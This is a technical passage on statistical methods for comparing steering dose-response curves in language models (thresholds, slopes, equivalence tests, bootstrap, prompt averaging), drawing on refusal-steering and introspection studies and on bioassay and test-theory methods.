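Pinto's single-author preprint, first posted in July 2026, shows that a full sweep can reveal things a single dose can't. It compares the same model in chat and agent settings, rather than a base model with its fine-tuned version. In the first version, Pinto reported one ratio per model, measured at one dose: the effect of steering in the agent setting divided by its effect in chat. In the current version, Pinto sweeps the dose and argues that this ratio can't show what changed.

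The study covers eight conditions across six models. In the chat setting, the model received a task in a single turn. In the agent setting, it received the same task, worded identically, inside a format for reasoning and using tools, with dummy tools that returned fixed results. Pinto built each steering vector from chat prompts and used it to raise or lower the refusal rate. A response counted if it was a coherent refusal. The chat prompt also contained an instruction encouraging compliance, which the agent prompt lacked, so the comparison includes the effect of removing that instruction.

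Pinto also set an upper limit on the doses he trusted. Above that limit, the steering vector separated the two settings no better than random directions did, and a condition passed only if both thresholds were below it. These are the results for the four conditions that passed and in which steering made refusals more common:

| Model | Chat threshold | Agent threshold | Difference (95% interval) | Agent effect ÷ chat effect, across doses |
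|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | +1.01 (0.78 to 1.27) | 0.067 to 1.108 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.76 | 17.53 | −0.24 (−1.30 to 0.82) | 0.905 to 2.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.01 | 20.64 | −12.37 (−13.73 to −10.88) | 0.835 to 10.050 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | −886 (−945 to −806) | Not analysed |

A ratio above 1 suggests that steering works better in the agent setting, and a ratio below 1 suggests that it works worse. In all five conditions where Pinto calculated the ratio, it was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. A threshold shift alone can produce this pattern. For the earlier base model and model A, the ratio of the changes from dose zero falls from 2.2 at dose 2 to 0.98 at dose 8, because model A starts from a higher rate and has less room to rise.

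Opposite threshold shifts can give nearly the same ratio. Llama needed more steering as an agent than in chat, and Qwen 2.5 7B needed less. Yet Llama's ratio at dose 9 was 1.00 (interval 0.99 to 1.02), and Qwen's at dose 53 was 1.04 (interval 1.00 to 1.08). Pinto compared 80 pairs of readings with opposite shifts and found overlapping intervals in only nine.

The threshold differences are in each model's own dose units, so Gemma's 886 isn't comparable with Qwen's 12. The proportional changes are similar, with Gemma's agent threshold at 62% of its chat threshold and Qwen 2.5 7B's at 63%. Differences in activation size don't explain the pattern. Activations were 9–14% smaller in the agent setting, which would make every push relatively stronger and lower every agent threshold, but Llama's rose.

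Pinto then tested whether a sideways or a vertical change better explained the difference between the two curves. He fitted two equally complex models, one that altered the chat curve along the dose axis and one that rescaled its height. The sideways model fitted better in all five conditions, and in four of the five after he removed the doses above the trusted limit. In the median condition, just sliding the curve achieved about 95% of the available improvement in fit.

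Even so, at least three of the five conditions were not pure threshold shifts by the strict definition, which requires the gap between the curves to be the same at every response level. Pinto compared the gap at 25% of the full response with the gap at 75%, and the two differed reliably in those three conditions. In Llama, the gap was 1.25 at the 10% level and 0.78 at the 90% level, which suggests that the agent curve was somewhat steeper as well as further right, though the two intervals overlap. The size of the difference also varied by up to a factor of three with the curve formula, but its direction was stable, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the shifts than for their exact size.

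The evidence for upward shifts is weaker than for downward ones. Llama is the only accepted model whose threshold rose, and its interval includes zero once the fit excludes doses above the limit (+1.35, from −0.03 to 1.59). Pinto's checks also made upward shifts harder to detect, because a higher threshold is closer to the doses at which the output breaks down. The same bias would affect a study of safety training, because the training might raise the threshold for a harmful behaviour so far that the condition fails the checks and is excluded from the results.

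An AI system ran most of the research. According to Pinto, it wrote the plans in advance, built the tools and scored the outcomes, while he set the direction and reviewed the results. He published the plans, including the predictions that failed, but the findings still need independent replication.

### When collapsing output looks like a threshold shift

The largest upward shift in Pinto's data was an error. When he steered OLMo 2 7B towards refusal, the fitted threshold rose from 16.7 in chat to 37.1 when the model acted as an agent. The difference was 20.4, with an interval from 18.9 to 21.8, and the error can't be detected from that interval.

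The agent's refusal rate was 99.5 percentage points above its starting level at dose 30, then fell back to about its starting level at dose 43. Only 23% of the agent's responses were coherent at dose 30, and 1% at dose 43. In chat, none of the 200 responses at dose 43 were coherent, so the chat curve has no point at that dose. The agent curve does, because two responses were coherent. With so few responses, the software couldn't calculate an uncertainty for that point and used the smallest one it allowed, so the point got the most weight even though it was the least reliable.

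The logistic formula can't rise and then fall, and the fitted curve matched only the fall. It started high and dropped to zero, with its halfway point at dose 37.1, between the two doses where the output broke down. That point marks the collapse rather than the start of refusals. Pinto excluded the condition because it failed the check on trusted doses.

The experimenter could also have caught this by simply comparing the fitted threshold with the dose at which the raw data first cross the halfway level. For OLMo, the raw crossing points put the agent threshold 3.6 units below the chat threshold, while the fit put it above. The two methods gave different directions for the shift in both conditions that failed the check on trusted doses, and in none of the six that passed. Pinto doesn't treat the OLMo crossing as a corrected estimate, which seems right because most responses at the upper doses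 were incoherent.

### When steering favours one answer

Even coherent output can mislead if steering makes one answer more likely whatever the question. This problem arose in *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether models can detect changes to their own activations. The researchers injected concept vectors into Llama 3.1 8B while it read a sentence, then asked whether it had detected an injected thought in that sentence. They measured the log-odds of "yes" against "no", which is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, and counted a detection when the injection raised the log-odds above their level without injection.

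Detection accuracy rose with injection strength only because the injections made "yes" more likely on every question. For injections at the first layer, accuracy rose from 59.5% at strength 1 to 97.3% at strength 5. The researchers then repeated the injections with control questions whose true answer is no, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" At the first layer and strength 5, the log-odds of "yes" rose by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the control questions. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two changes had a correlation of 0.999, and the average difference between them was −0.01.

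The same shift could produce a false difference between a base and a fine-tuned model. Suppose steering raises the log-odds of "yes" on every question by 1 per unit of dose in the base model and by 2 in the fine-tuned model. On the detection question alone, the fine-tuned model's slope would be twice as steep, although neither model detects anything. Both models should therefore be asked the control questions at every dose, and sensitivity measured as the rise in log-odds on the detection question minus the rise on the controls.

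Controls whose true answer is no can't distinguish a shift towards "yes" from noise that pulls every answer towards 50%. Adding questions whose true answer is yes solves this:

| Question under injection | If the model detects the injection | If steering favours "yes" | If steering adds noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did you detect an injected thought? | "Yes" rises | "Yes" rises | "Yes" rises towards 50% |
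| Can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | No change | "Yes" rises | "Yes" rises towards 50% |
| Is the sun larger than the moon? | No change | "Yes" stays high | "Yes" falls towards 50% |

Other work found the same problem. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports a matching shift in the same Llama model. The online post *Introspection or entropy?* found that injection raised the score for "yes" on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?". *Introspection or confusion?* found that detection and control questions followed the same pattern across layers and strengths in Mistral 22B.

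But "yes" answers to unrelated questions do not rise in every model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey's study of Claude models, found no rise in Claude Opus 4.1. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 20 factual questions on a Qwen and a Llama model, with 750 steered trials per question in each, and also found little bias toward "yes". However, "yes" answers became far more common with absurd questions that were closer to the detection question, so easy factual questions may be too weak a control. Counting answers can also miss a shift that the log-odds would reveal. In the Llama model that Hahami and colleagues tested, the log-odds of "yes" started at −3.96, so even a rise of 3.19 left "no" the more likely answer on average.

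A task with no "yes" answer avoids the bias. Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. It answered correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When they injected two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger, accuracy reached 83%, compared with 50% by chance. Both results held only for injections in early layers. They show that the model was sensitive to the injection, which the yes-or-no test had not shown.

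That sensitivity may not be specific to injections. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported these as injections too, so they may only have noticed that something was unusual. In a related control for self-correction, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered Llama 3.3 70B the off-topic opening of a steered answer and let it continue. It restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% under steering on the same source prompts. Off-topic text alone could trigger a restart, so a curve of restarts against steering strength may partly measure how the model reacts to its own earlier words.

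## Fitting the curves and testing what changed

A finished sweep gives the number of responses that showed the behaviour and the number that didn't, for each model at each dose. The analysis uses these counts to estimate each model's threshold and slope, then tests whether fine-tuning changed the threshold, the slope or both. The simplest version uses two doses, assumes a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, and needs only a calculator.

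### A worked example

Suppose a base model and a fine-tuned model each respond to 200 prompts at dose 3 and again at dose 5. In case 1, the fine-tuned model has the same response rates as model A from earlier, which had a lower threshold. In case 2, it has the same rates as model B, which had a steeper slope.

| | Positive at dose 3 | Positive at dose 5 | Log-odds at dose 3 | Log-odds at dose 5 | Slope | Threshold |
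|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 54 (27%) | 146 (73%) | −0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 4.0 |
| Case 1 (lower threshold) | 100 (50%) | 176 (88%) | 0.00 | 1.99 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| Case 2 (steeper slope) | 24 (12%) | 176 (88%) | −1.99 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 4.0 |

The counts give the base model log-odds of ln(54/146) = −0.99 at dose 3. The doses are two units apart, so the slope is half the rise in log-odds between them. The threshold is the dose at which the line through the two points crosses zero.

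The standard error of the slope difference measures how much that difference would typically vary by chance. The variance of a log-odds is roughly 1/positives + 1/negatives. Summed over both doses, this is 0.051 for the base model and 0.067 for case 1, or 0.118 in total. Each slope is half the difference in log-odds between the doses, so the standard error is half the square root of 0.118, or 0.17.

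The slope difference is therefore 0.00 in case 1 (standard error 0.17) and 1.00 in case 2 (standard error 0.19). The difference in case 2 is far too large to be chance. A similar calculation shows that the threshold falls by 1.0 in case 1 (standard error 0.18) and does not change in case 2 (standard error 0.14). Someone who compared only thresholds would miss the change in case 2, a risk that Kuss et al. (2005) point out for perception experiments.

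This arithmetic treats the four groups of responses as independent samples, but they usually aren't, because both models get the same prompts at every dose. A bootstrap, described below, can account for this dependence.

Statistical software does the same calculation with one logistic regression for both models:

log-odds = b₀ + b₁x + b₂G + b₃xG

Here x is the dose, and G is 0 for the base model and 1 for the fine-tuned model. The last term is the interaction between dose and model. Its coefficient, b₃, is the slope difference, so it is 0.00 in case 1 and 1.00 in case 2.

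The coefficient b₂ is the difference between the two intercepts, not the two thresholds. If the dose is entered as x − 4, b₂ becomes the difference in log-odds at the base model's threshold, which is 1.00 in case 1 and zero in case 2. Centering the dose this way doesn't change b₃.

### Comparing nested fits

Another way to test what changed is to fit the curves several times, letting a different set of parameters vary between the models each time, and see which fits describe the data well. Two fits are nested if one is a restricted version of the other. For example, a fit in which both models share a slope is nested in a fit in which each model has its own slope.

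A likelihood-ratio test compares nested fits by their likelihood, which is the probability of the observed counts under the fitted curves. Freeing a parameter cannot lower the likelihood. The test statistic is twice the increase in the log-likelihood. If freeing one parameter makes no real difference, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, and lower values are better. It can also compare fits that aren't nested, such as one where only the threshold differs and one where only the slope differs.

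In the table below, "misfit" is the likelihood-ratio statistic against a fit that reproduces all four counts exactly.

| What may differ between the models | Parameters | Case 1 misfit | Case 1 AIC above best | Case 2 misfit | Case 2 AIC above best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 37 | 35 | 29 | 27 |
| Threshold only | 3 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 29 |
| Slope only | 3 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold and slope | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

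In case 1, fitting a separate threshold for each model removes nearly all the misfit, and adding separate slopes doesn't improve the fit further. In case 2, separate thresholds don't improve the fit, but separate slopes remove the misfit.

AIC can provide strong evidence that two slopes differ, but only weak evidence that they are equal. It adds a penalty of 2 for each extra parameter, so the AIC of the fit with a shared slope can be at most 2 lower than that of the fit with separate slopes, however many prompts the experimenter runs.

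With a full sweep, the experimenter can use the four-parameter curve. A sensible order is to fit it first with both models sharing all four parameters, then let the threshold differ between them, then let the slope, the floor or the ceiling differ as well, and finally let all four differ. The third step needs three separate fits, one for each added parameter, because if only the slope and threshold can differ, a change in the ceiling can appear as a change in slope.

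Testing both models at five doses gives ten response rates, and fitting a separate four-parameter curve to each model uses eight parameters. That leaves only two degrees of freedom for checking whether the formula fits, so more doses would help. Wichmann and Hill list several reasons for a poor fit, including the wrong curve, responses that depend on each other, and an observer who learns or tires. They also warn that the usual tables for judging fit can be unreliable with small data sets, and recommend simulation instead.

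Simulation can also calibrate the comparison between nested fits, which is especially useful when the floor is close to zero, because the 3.84 cut-off may then be wrong. The experimenter generates many artificial data sets from the restricted fit, analyses each as the real data was analysed, and counts how often the statistic is at least as large as the real one.

### The same problem in drug testing and exams

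Biologists have long tested whether one response curve is a sideways copy of another. In a bioassay, they measure a drug's strength by comparing its effect on living material with that of a standard. *Confidence intervals in general regression models that utilize uncertain prior information* (2020) describes a version with yes-or-no responses, in which each of two compounds has its own logistic regression on log-dose. Parallelism holds if, for some fixed λ, every dose d of compound A has the same effect as a dose λd of compound B. The factor λ works like an input gain. Since the regressions use log-dose, the test for parallelism is whether their slopes are equal.

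If two compounds' response curves aren't parallel, no single number describes how much stronger one compound is, because the difference depends on the response level at which they're compared. The same is true of a base model and its fine-tuned version.

*A New Model to Calibrate a Reference Standard for Bovine Tuberculin Purified Protein Derivative in the Target Species* compared batches of a tuberculosis skin-test reagent in guinea pigs. Its model used an interaction between batch and log-concentration to test whether the batches' curves were parallel, and a squared log-concentration term to check for curvature. It also let each animal have its own average response. In a comparison of language models, prompts would take the place of the animals, and the squared term would show whether log-odds rise in a straight line with dose.

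Exam designers face the same problem with differential item functioning, which occurs when people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) describes the logistic regression that Swaminathan and Rogers proposed in 1990 to detect this. It has terms for ability, group and their interaction, so replacing ability with dose and group with model gives the regression above.

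If only the group term matters, the functioning is uniform, meaning the question is harder for one group by the same amount, in log-odds, at every ability. This corresponds to a threshold shift. If the interaction matters, the functioning is non-uniform, which corresponds to a change in slope. The usual procedure tests the interaction first, and tests the group term only in a fit without the interaction. A four-parameter version also lets the floor and ceiling differ between groups.

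A steering experiment is easier than an exam in one respect, because the experimenter sets the dose and knows it exactly. Exam designers have to estimate ability, often from the total score on the same exam.

Exam research also offers ways to measure the size of a difference, such as the area between the two curves. The signed area, which subtracts the regions where one curve is lower from those where it is higher, equals the threshold difference whatever the slopes are. In units of dose, it is 1.0 in case 1 and zero in case 2. The unsigned area, which adds all the regions together, is 0.69 in case 2. Together, the two areas distinguish a sideways shift from a pivot around a fixed threshold.

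Effect size matters because a large enough sample makes even a trivial difference statistically significant. The usual exam guidelines treat a uniform difference as negligible if it lowers a 50% chance of success to no less than about 39%, and as large if it lowers that chance to 35% or less. These limits suit exam questions and aren't a standard for language models, but an effect reported as a change in response rate is much easier to interpret than one reported as a coefficient.

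Some evidence suggests that slopes are less stable than thresholds. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 language models the same 250 school maths questions in 11 languages and fitted a curve to each question, with the models' ability on the horizontal axis. They then measured how consistently the questions ranked across languages, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.53 for difficulty, which is the curve's threshold, but only 0.19 for slope. Within one language, separate halves of the models gave similar estimates, so estimation noise doesn't fully explain the gap. The study compares translations rather than base and fine-tuned models, but it is a reason to check that a claimed slope change also appears on a new set of prompts before believing it.

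### Showing that two slopes are equal

In case 1, the estimated slope difference is zero, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.34 to 0.34. The fine-tuned model's slope could plausibly be a third lower or higher than the base model's, and this test couldn't have detected a modest difference.

Callahan and Sajjadi (2003), in *Testing the Null Hypothesis for a Specified Difference*, argued that a test of equality is the wrong way to establish parallelism. Hauck, Capen and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing Parallelism Prior to Determining Relative Potency*, reached the same conclusion while revising a chapter of the US Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for medicines. They point out that a precise assay can fail the test because of a tiny difference, while a clearly faulty one can pass because its measurements are too noisy to reveal the fault.

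Both problems are easy to reproduce here. With only 20 prompts per dose, the standard error in case 2 would be 0.60, so the test would miss a doubling of the slope more than half the time. With 20,000 prompts per dose, the standard error in case 1 would be about 0.017, and a slope of 1.05 instead of 1.00 would be statistically significant even though it would barely affect the model's behaviour.

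Hauck and colleagues recommend equivalence testing. The researcher sets a margin in advance, the largest difference that would still be unimportant, and claims equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. A 5% error rate calls for a 90% interval, as *Similarity of multiple dose-response curves in interlaboratory studies in regulatory toxicology* (2020) explains in general form. The researcher needs to rule out a difference that is too large in either direction, and each end of a 90% interval leaves out 5%.

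If the margin for the slope difference is 0.2, the 90% interval in case 1 is too wide, since it extends 1.645 × 0.17 = 0.28 on either side of zero. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so with about 400 prompts per dose the interval would just fit within the margin if the estimate were exactly zero.

Even if the true slopes are equal, an experiment with 400 prompts per dose has almost no chance of showing it. The chance rises to about 50% with 800 prompts and 80% with roughly 1,260. By contrast, 200 prompts were plenty to detect the doubled slope in case 2. An experiment designed only to find differences will therefore usually be too small to show that a change was a pure threshold shift.

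Better doses can reduce the number of prompts needed. If the experimenter tests both models at doses 1.6 and 6.4 instead of 3 and 5, the standard error in case 1 falls to 0.12, and the 90% interval barely fits within the margin with the original 200 prompts per dose. Spacing the doses farther apart improves precision here as much as doubling the number of prompts.

The conclusion about the slope can be steeper, shallower, equivalent or uncertain. Case 2's slope is steeper, since its 90% interval of 0.68 to 1.31 lies entirely above the margin. Case 1's slope is uncertain. Its threshold clearly fell, but the data don't establish that its slope stayed the same.

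In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) used a similar rule to study steering in compressed language models, which store their weights with fewer bits. They matched the compressed and original models on how strongly steering changed their sentiment, then compared how much this steering reduced each model's accuracy on maths problems, with a margin of 3 percentage points.

Before the study, Bhandari and Wade calculated that realistic amounts of data from a single model would have almost no chance of showing equivalence, so they planned to pool several models. Every individual comparison was inconclusive. Across three models, the pooled interval for 8-bit compression ran from −2.6 to +0.7 points, which is within the equivalence margin. The interval for 4-bit compression ran from −6.7 to +3.3 points, which is inconclusive. They call the pooled results descriptive because they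 had planned a larger pool. The study doesn't compare slopes or fine-tuned models, but it shows how much data it can take to show equivalence in steering work.

### Choosing the margin

Whether case 1 passes depends heavily on the margin. Drug researchers often set the margin as a ratio of slopes instead of a difference. *Development of an In Vitro Test Method to Replace an Animal-Based Potency Test for Pertactin Antigen in Multivalent Vaccines* replaced a test of equality with an equivalence test and provisionally allowed slope ratios from 0.67 to 1.50. The 90% interval for the ratio in case 1 is 0.75 to 1.33, so the counts that failed with a margin of 0.2 would pass within those limits. An experimenter who chooses the margin after seeing the interval can get either result.

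*The First WHO International Standard for Adalimumab* describes a way to set the margin from data. Laboratories tested duplicates of one sample under different codes, so any difference between the fitted curves had to come from the assay. The researchers set each limit at the 95th percentile of these differences, which was 1.38 for the ratio of the slopes. The equivalent for a language model would be to sweep the base model repeatedly on different sets of prompts and measure how much its slope varies.

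The weakness of that method is that noisier experiments get wider margins. An alternative is to base the margin on how large a difference in behaviour would matter. If two curves have the same threshold and slopes of 1.0 and 1.2, their response rates differ by at most about 4 percentage points. With slopes of 1.0 and 0.8, the largest gap is about 5 points. A margin of 0.2 therefore treats gaps of up to about 5 points as unimportant.

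The experimenter can also apply a margin to the distance between the curves. *Equivalence tests for binary efficacy-toxicity responses* (2019) does this for two treatments, using the largest gap between their fitted curves at any dose. The paper describes margins of 10 to 20 percentage points as reasonable for medical treatments. A threshold shift alone would fail this test, since the curves in case 1 are up to 24 points apart. To test for a pure shift, the experimenter would first slide one fitted curve by the estimated threshold difference and then measure the largest remaining gap.

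When the floor and ceiling can vary, they have to match as well as the slope. *The First WHO International Standard for Harmonizing the Biological Activity of Bevacizumab* fitted four-parameter curves for a cancer drug, showed that the slope and both asymptotes were equivalent, and only then fitted the curves together with shared values to estimate relative potency. The same order works for a threshold shift in a language model. The shared fit comes last because it assumes that the slope and asymptotes are equivalent, which has to be tested first.

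### Resampling whole prompts

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeating the analysis on resampled data. In a steering sweep with 200 prompts, the experimenter draws 200 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. For each drawn prompt, the experimenter includes all the responses from both models at every dose. The experimenter then refits the curves, records the differences in threshold, slope, floor and ceiling, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The range covering the middle 90% of the recorded slope differences is the 90% interval for the slope difference.

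Drawing individual responses instead would separate responses to the same prompt. Some prompts trigger the behaviour easily in both models, so comparing the models on identical prompts cancels part of the variation between prompts. Drawing whole prompts will often give a narrower interval than the hand calculation does, though the interval can also be wider.

Treating ten responses to each of 20 prompts as 200 independent results is a more serious error, because it can make the interval much too narrow. Resampling whole prompts avoids this, but 20 prompts are still a small sample of the situations in which the behaviour could occur.

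The bootstrap covers only the variation it resamples, so if the experimenter keeps the same steering vector throughout, the interval doesn't include uncertainty from the examples used to build that vector. Bhandari and Wade ran each condition five times, with new examples for the vector and new test items each time. Repeating both models' runs this way would show whether a change in slope depends on the particular vector.

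### How an ignored floor or ceiling changes the slope

The two-dose example assumed a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, but two doses are too few to test either assumption. The base model's rates of 27% and 73% fit a curve with a ceiling of 100%, a threshold of 4 and a slope of 1.0. They fit a curve with a ceiling of 80%, a threshold of 3.4 and a slope of 1.5 equally well, and more prompts at doses 3 and 5 wouldn't help decide between the two.

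Assuming the wrong ceiling can distort the slope, as the earlier example of a blink showed. Suppose the fine-tuned model has a threshold of 3 and a slope of 1, as in case 1, but 10% of its responses are garbled and never count as showing the behaviour. Its ceiling is then 90%, and its rates at doses 3 and 5 are 45% and 79%. Fitting these rates with an assumed ceiling of 100% gives a slope of 0.77 and a threshold of 3.26. Fine-tuning would then appear to have made the response shallower, although it changed only the threshold and the ceiling.

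That false slope difference is about 1.4 standard errors with 200 prompts per dose, so the experimenter would probably dismiss it. With 2,000 prompts per dose, it would exceed four standard errors and look conclusive.

Wichmann and Hill found the same problem in a large simulation. They generated data from a known curve for an observer who made errors unrelated to the stimulus, at rates from 0 to 5%. They varied the stimulus strengths and used from 120 to 960 trials per data set. When they fixed the curve's ceiling at 100%, the fit underestimated the slope by up to 30%. More trials narrowed the confidence interval but did not remove the bias, so with 960 trials the true value often lay outside the 95% interval.

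Fixing the ceiling slightly below 100% worked only when the chosen error rate was within about one percentage point of the true one. Letting the fit estimate the error rate, within a range of 0 to 6%, removed nearly all the bias in the threshold and slope when there were enough trials, even though the estimates of the error rate itself were poor.

That narrow range makes sense for a person who occasionally blinks, but it may be too narrow for a fine-tuned model, whose ceiling could be 70% because fine-tuning changed how often the behaviour occurs at high doses. The experimenter then needs a wider range and several doses near the top of the curve, below the point where the output breaks down. Wichmann and Hill warn that without readings there, a fit can give a low ceiling for an observer who performs well.

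The bias was worst when the data included strong stimuli, where the observer should have answered almost perfectly. This conflicts with the earlier advice to spread the doses out. Doses 1.6 and 6.4 are better than 3 and 5 for estimating the slope if the floor and ceiling are right, but they are more sensitive to an error in either. A false floor of 5% hardly affects the base model's log-odds near its threshold but raises them from −4.0 to −2.6 at dose zero. This is another reason to measure near the floor and ceiling and estimate both from the data.

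### How the response scale can create an interaction

Case 1 has no slope difference when the response is measured in log-odds, but in percentage points the base model's rate rises by 46 between doses 3 and 5, while the fine-tuned model's rises by only 38. The table gives the rise on four scales, all of which put response rates in the same order.

| Response scale | Base model | Case 1 | Case 2 |
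|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 46 | 38 | 76 |
| Log-odds | 1.99 | 1.99 | 3.98 |
| −log(−log p) | 1.43 | 1.69 | 2.81 |
| log(−log(1 − p)) | 1.43 | 1.12 | 2.81 |

In case 1, the model's response curve looks shallower than the base model's on two scales, equally steep on one, and steeper on another. In case 2, the model's curve is steeper than the base model's on all four scales.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained this difference for memory research. Suppose people remember less after 20 seconds than after 5, and the drop in correct answers is larger in one condition than in another. This doesn't necessarily mean that forgetting is faster in that condition, because researchers want to know about the quality of the memory, and the percentage of correct answers may not rise in proportion to it. Loftus drew four possible relationships between memory quality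 and the percentage of correct answers. Forgetting was faster in that condition under two of them, equally fast under another, and slower under the last.

If the curves cross, no change of scale that keeps the rates in order can remove the interaction. In case 2, fine-tuning lowers the response at dose 3 and raises it at dose 5, and this will be true on any such scale. Chance could also produce a crossing, but both differences here are nearly four standard errors. In case 1, the fine-tuned model's rate is higher at both doses, so a change of scale can remove or reverse the interaction.

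Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, extend the warning to every experiment with two factors at two levels each. These experiments measure the average effect of each factor and the interaction between them. They argue that the smallest of these three effects is always uninterpretable, and in case 1 the smallest is the interaction.

Three models and three doses allow a stronger test, even if no curves cross. Suppose that on some scale each response is the sum of a model effect and a dose effect. If model R responds more at dose b than model Q does at dose c, and Q responds more at dose a than model P does at dose b, then R must respond more at dose a than P does at dose c, because the shared terms cancel when the two inequalities are added. In one of Loftus's numerical examples, the first two comparisons hold (70% against 65%, and 45% against 35%)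 but the last fails (50% against 55%), so no change of scale can remove the interaction. An experimenter could run this test on a base model and two later stages of its fine-tuning.

But some scales are better justified than others. Loftus makes an exception when researchers know how the response relates to the quantity they care about, because they can then convert the data and analyse them on the right scale. *Item Response Theory Models and Spurious Interaction Effects in Factorial ANOVA Designs* argues that exam scores from a fitted response model support more meaningful interactions than raw totals do.

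Researchers can also test a scale. Birnbaum (1974) studied how people judge the likeableness of someone described by two adjectives. The adjectives interacted, but a change of scale could have removed the interaction. In further experiments, participants judged how much two people differed in likeableness. The results supported the original rating scale, and no additive rule could have produced the order of the judged differences, so Birnbaum concluded that the interactions were real.

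For steering, log-odds are better justified than percentages because of the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues and the nearly straight lines that Xu and colleagues measured at small doses. Neither result guarantees that log-odds are the right scale for a particular behaviour, so a small interaction calls for caution when the curves don't cross.

Testing more doses can avoid the need to choose a response scale. Suppose the experimenter also tests the base model at doses 4 and 6 and finds rates of 50% and 88%. In case 1, the fine-tuned model reached the same rates at doses 3 and 5. It therefore needed one unit less at both response levels, which remains true on any scale that keeps the rates in order. This comparison tests directly for a sideways shift, though it still depends on the choice of dose axis. A full sweep allows the comparison at low, middle and high response levels, as in Pinto's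 study.

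## How averaging over prompts can change the slope

Each rate in a sweep is an average over many prompts at one dose. Some prompts trigger the behaviour at a weak dose and others need a strong one. The steepness of the averaged curve therefore depends both on how sharply the model's response to a single prompt rises and on how far apart the prompts' thresholds are. The interaction test measures only the combined effect, so even a clear difference in slope between a base and a fine-tuned model doesn't show whether fine-tuning changed the sharpness of the response to single prompts, the spread of thresholds, or both.

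### When every prompt switches on abruptly

If the model never shows the behaviour at doses below a prompt's threshold and always shows it at doses above, the averaged rate at dose 3 is the share of prompts with thresholds below 3. The averaged curve is therefore the cumulative distribution of the thresholds.

Toxicologists call this the tolerance distribution. Probit analysis, which Chester Bliss introduced in the 1930s for work on insecticides, assumes that each insect has a tolerance, the smallest dose that would kill it, and that tolerances follow a normal distribution, usually on a logarithmic dose axis. The less the tolerances vary, the steeper the fitted curve. Nobody can measure an individual insect's curve, because the insect can't be tested again after it dies, but an experimenter can measure a single prompt's curve by running that prompt at every dose.

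If thresholds are normally distributed across prompts with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.7, the average response rates at doses 2 to 6 are 12%, 28%, 50%, 72% and 88%. These are within about one percentage point of the base model's rates in the earlier examples, where it had a threshold of 4 and a slope of 1. Halving the standard deviation gives almost exactly the curve of model B, which had twice the slope. Both curves could therefore come from models whose response to each prompt jumps suddenly at that prompt's threshold.

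### When single prompts respond gradually too

Now suppose that each prompt has its own logistic curve, all with the same slope s, and that the thresholds are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The slope of the averaged curve is approximately

averaged slope = s / √(1 + 0.346 s²σ²)

The formula works because a logistic curve with slope s closely resembles a cumulative normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.7/s. Averaging over prompts adds the variance of the thresholds to the variance of that curve, so the averaged curve is less steep.

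Let s be 2 in both models, with an average threshold of 4. If the base model's thresholds have a standard deviation of 1.5, then s²σ² is 9 and the averaged slope is 2/√4.11, or about 1.0. If the fine-tuned model has the same threshold for every prompt, its averaged slope is 2.0. The averaged rates are:

| Dose | Base model (spread 1.5) | Fine-tuned model (no spread) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 2% |
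| 3 | 28% | 12% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 72% | 88% |
| 6 | 87% | 98% |

Fine-tuning has only made the model's responses to the prompts more alike, yet the slope appears to have doubled. The curves also cross, so no change of response scale would remove the interaction. Something similar could plausibly happen in practice, since a base model may react differently to five phrasings of one request, and training on many phrasings could teach it to treat them the same way.

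The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. These are the averaged slopes after several possible changes to the same base model:

| Change after fine-tuning | Slope for each prompt | Spread of thresholds | Averaged slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Spread halves | 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Spread doubles | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Each prompt's slope doubles | 4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Input gain of 2 | 4 | 0.75 | 2.0 |

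Doubling every prompt's slope while leaving the thresholds fixed hardly changes the averaged slope, because the spread of thresholds accounts for most of the curve's width. With a spread of 1.5, the averaged slope can't exceed about 1.1, however sharply the individual prompts respond. The two-dose experiment with 200 prompts per dose had a standard error of 0.17, so it would probably not detect the change. An input gain that doubles every prompt's slope also doubles the averaged slope, because it halves every threshold and therefore their spread.

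Threshold shifts can also change the slope of the averaged curve if they differ between prompts. If fine-tuning lowers the high thresholds more than the low ones, the thresholds move closer together and the averaged curve gets steeper. If the shifts are unrelated to the original thresholds, the thresholds spread out and the curve gets shallower. The averaged curve's threshold is more dependable than its slope, because when the prompts' thresholds are spread symmetrically, the curve still crosses its halfway level at their mean.

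### The same problem in comparisons between groups of people

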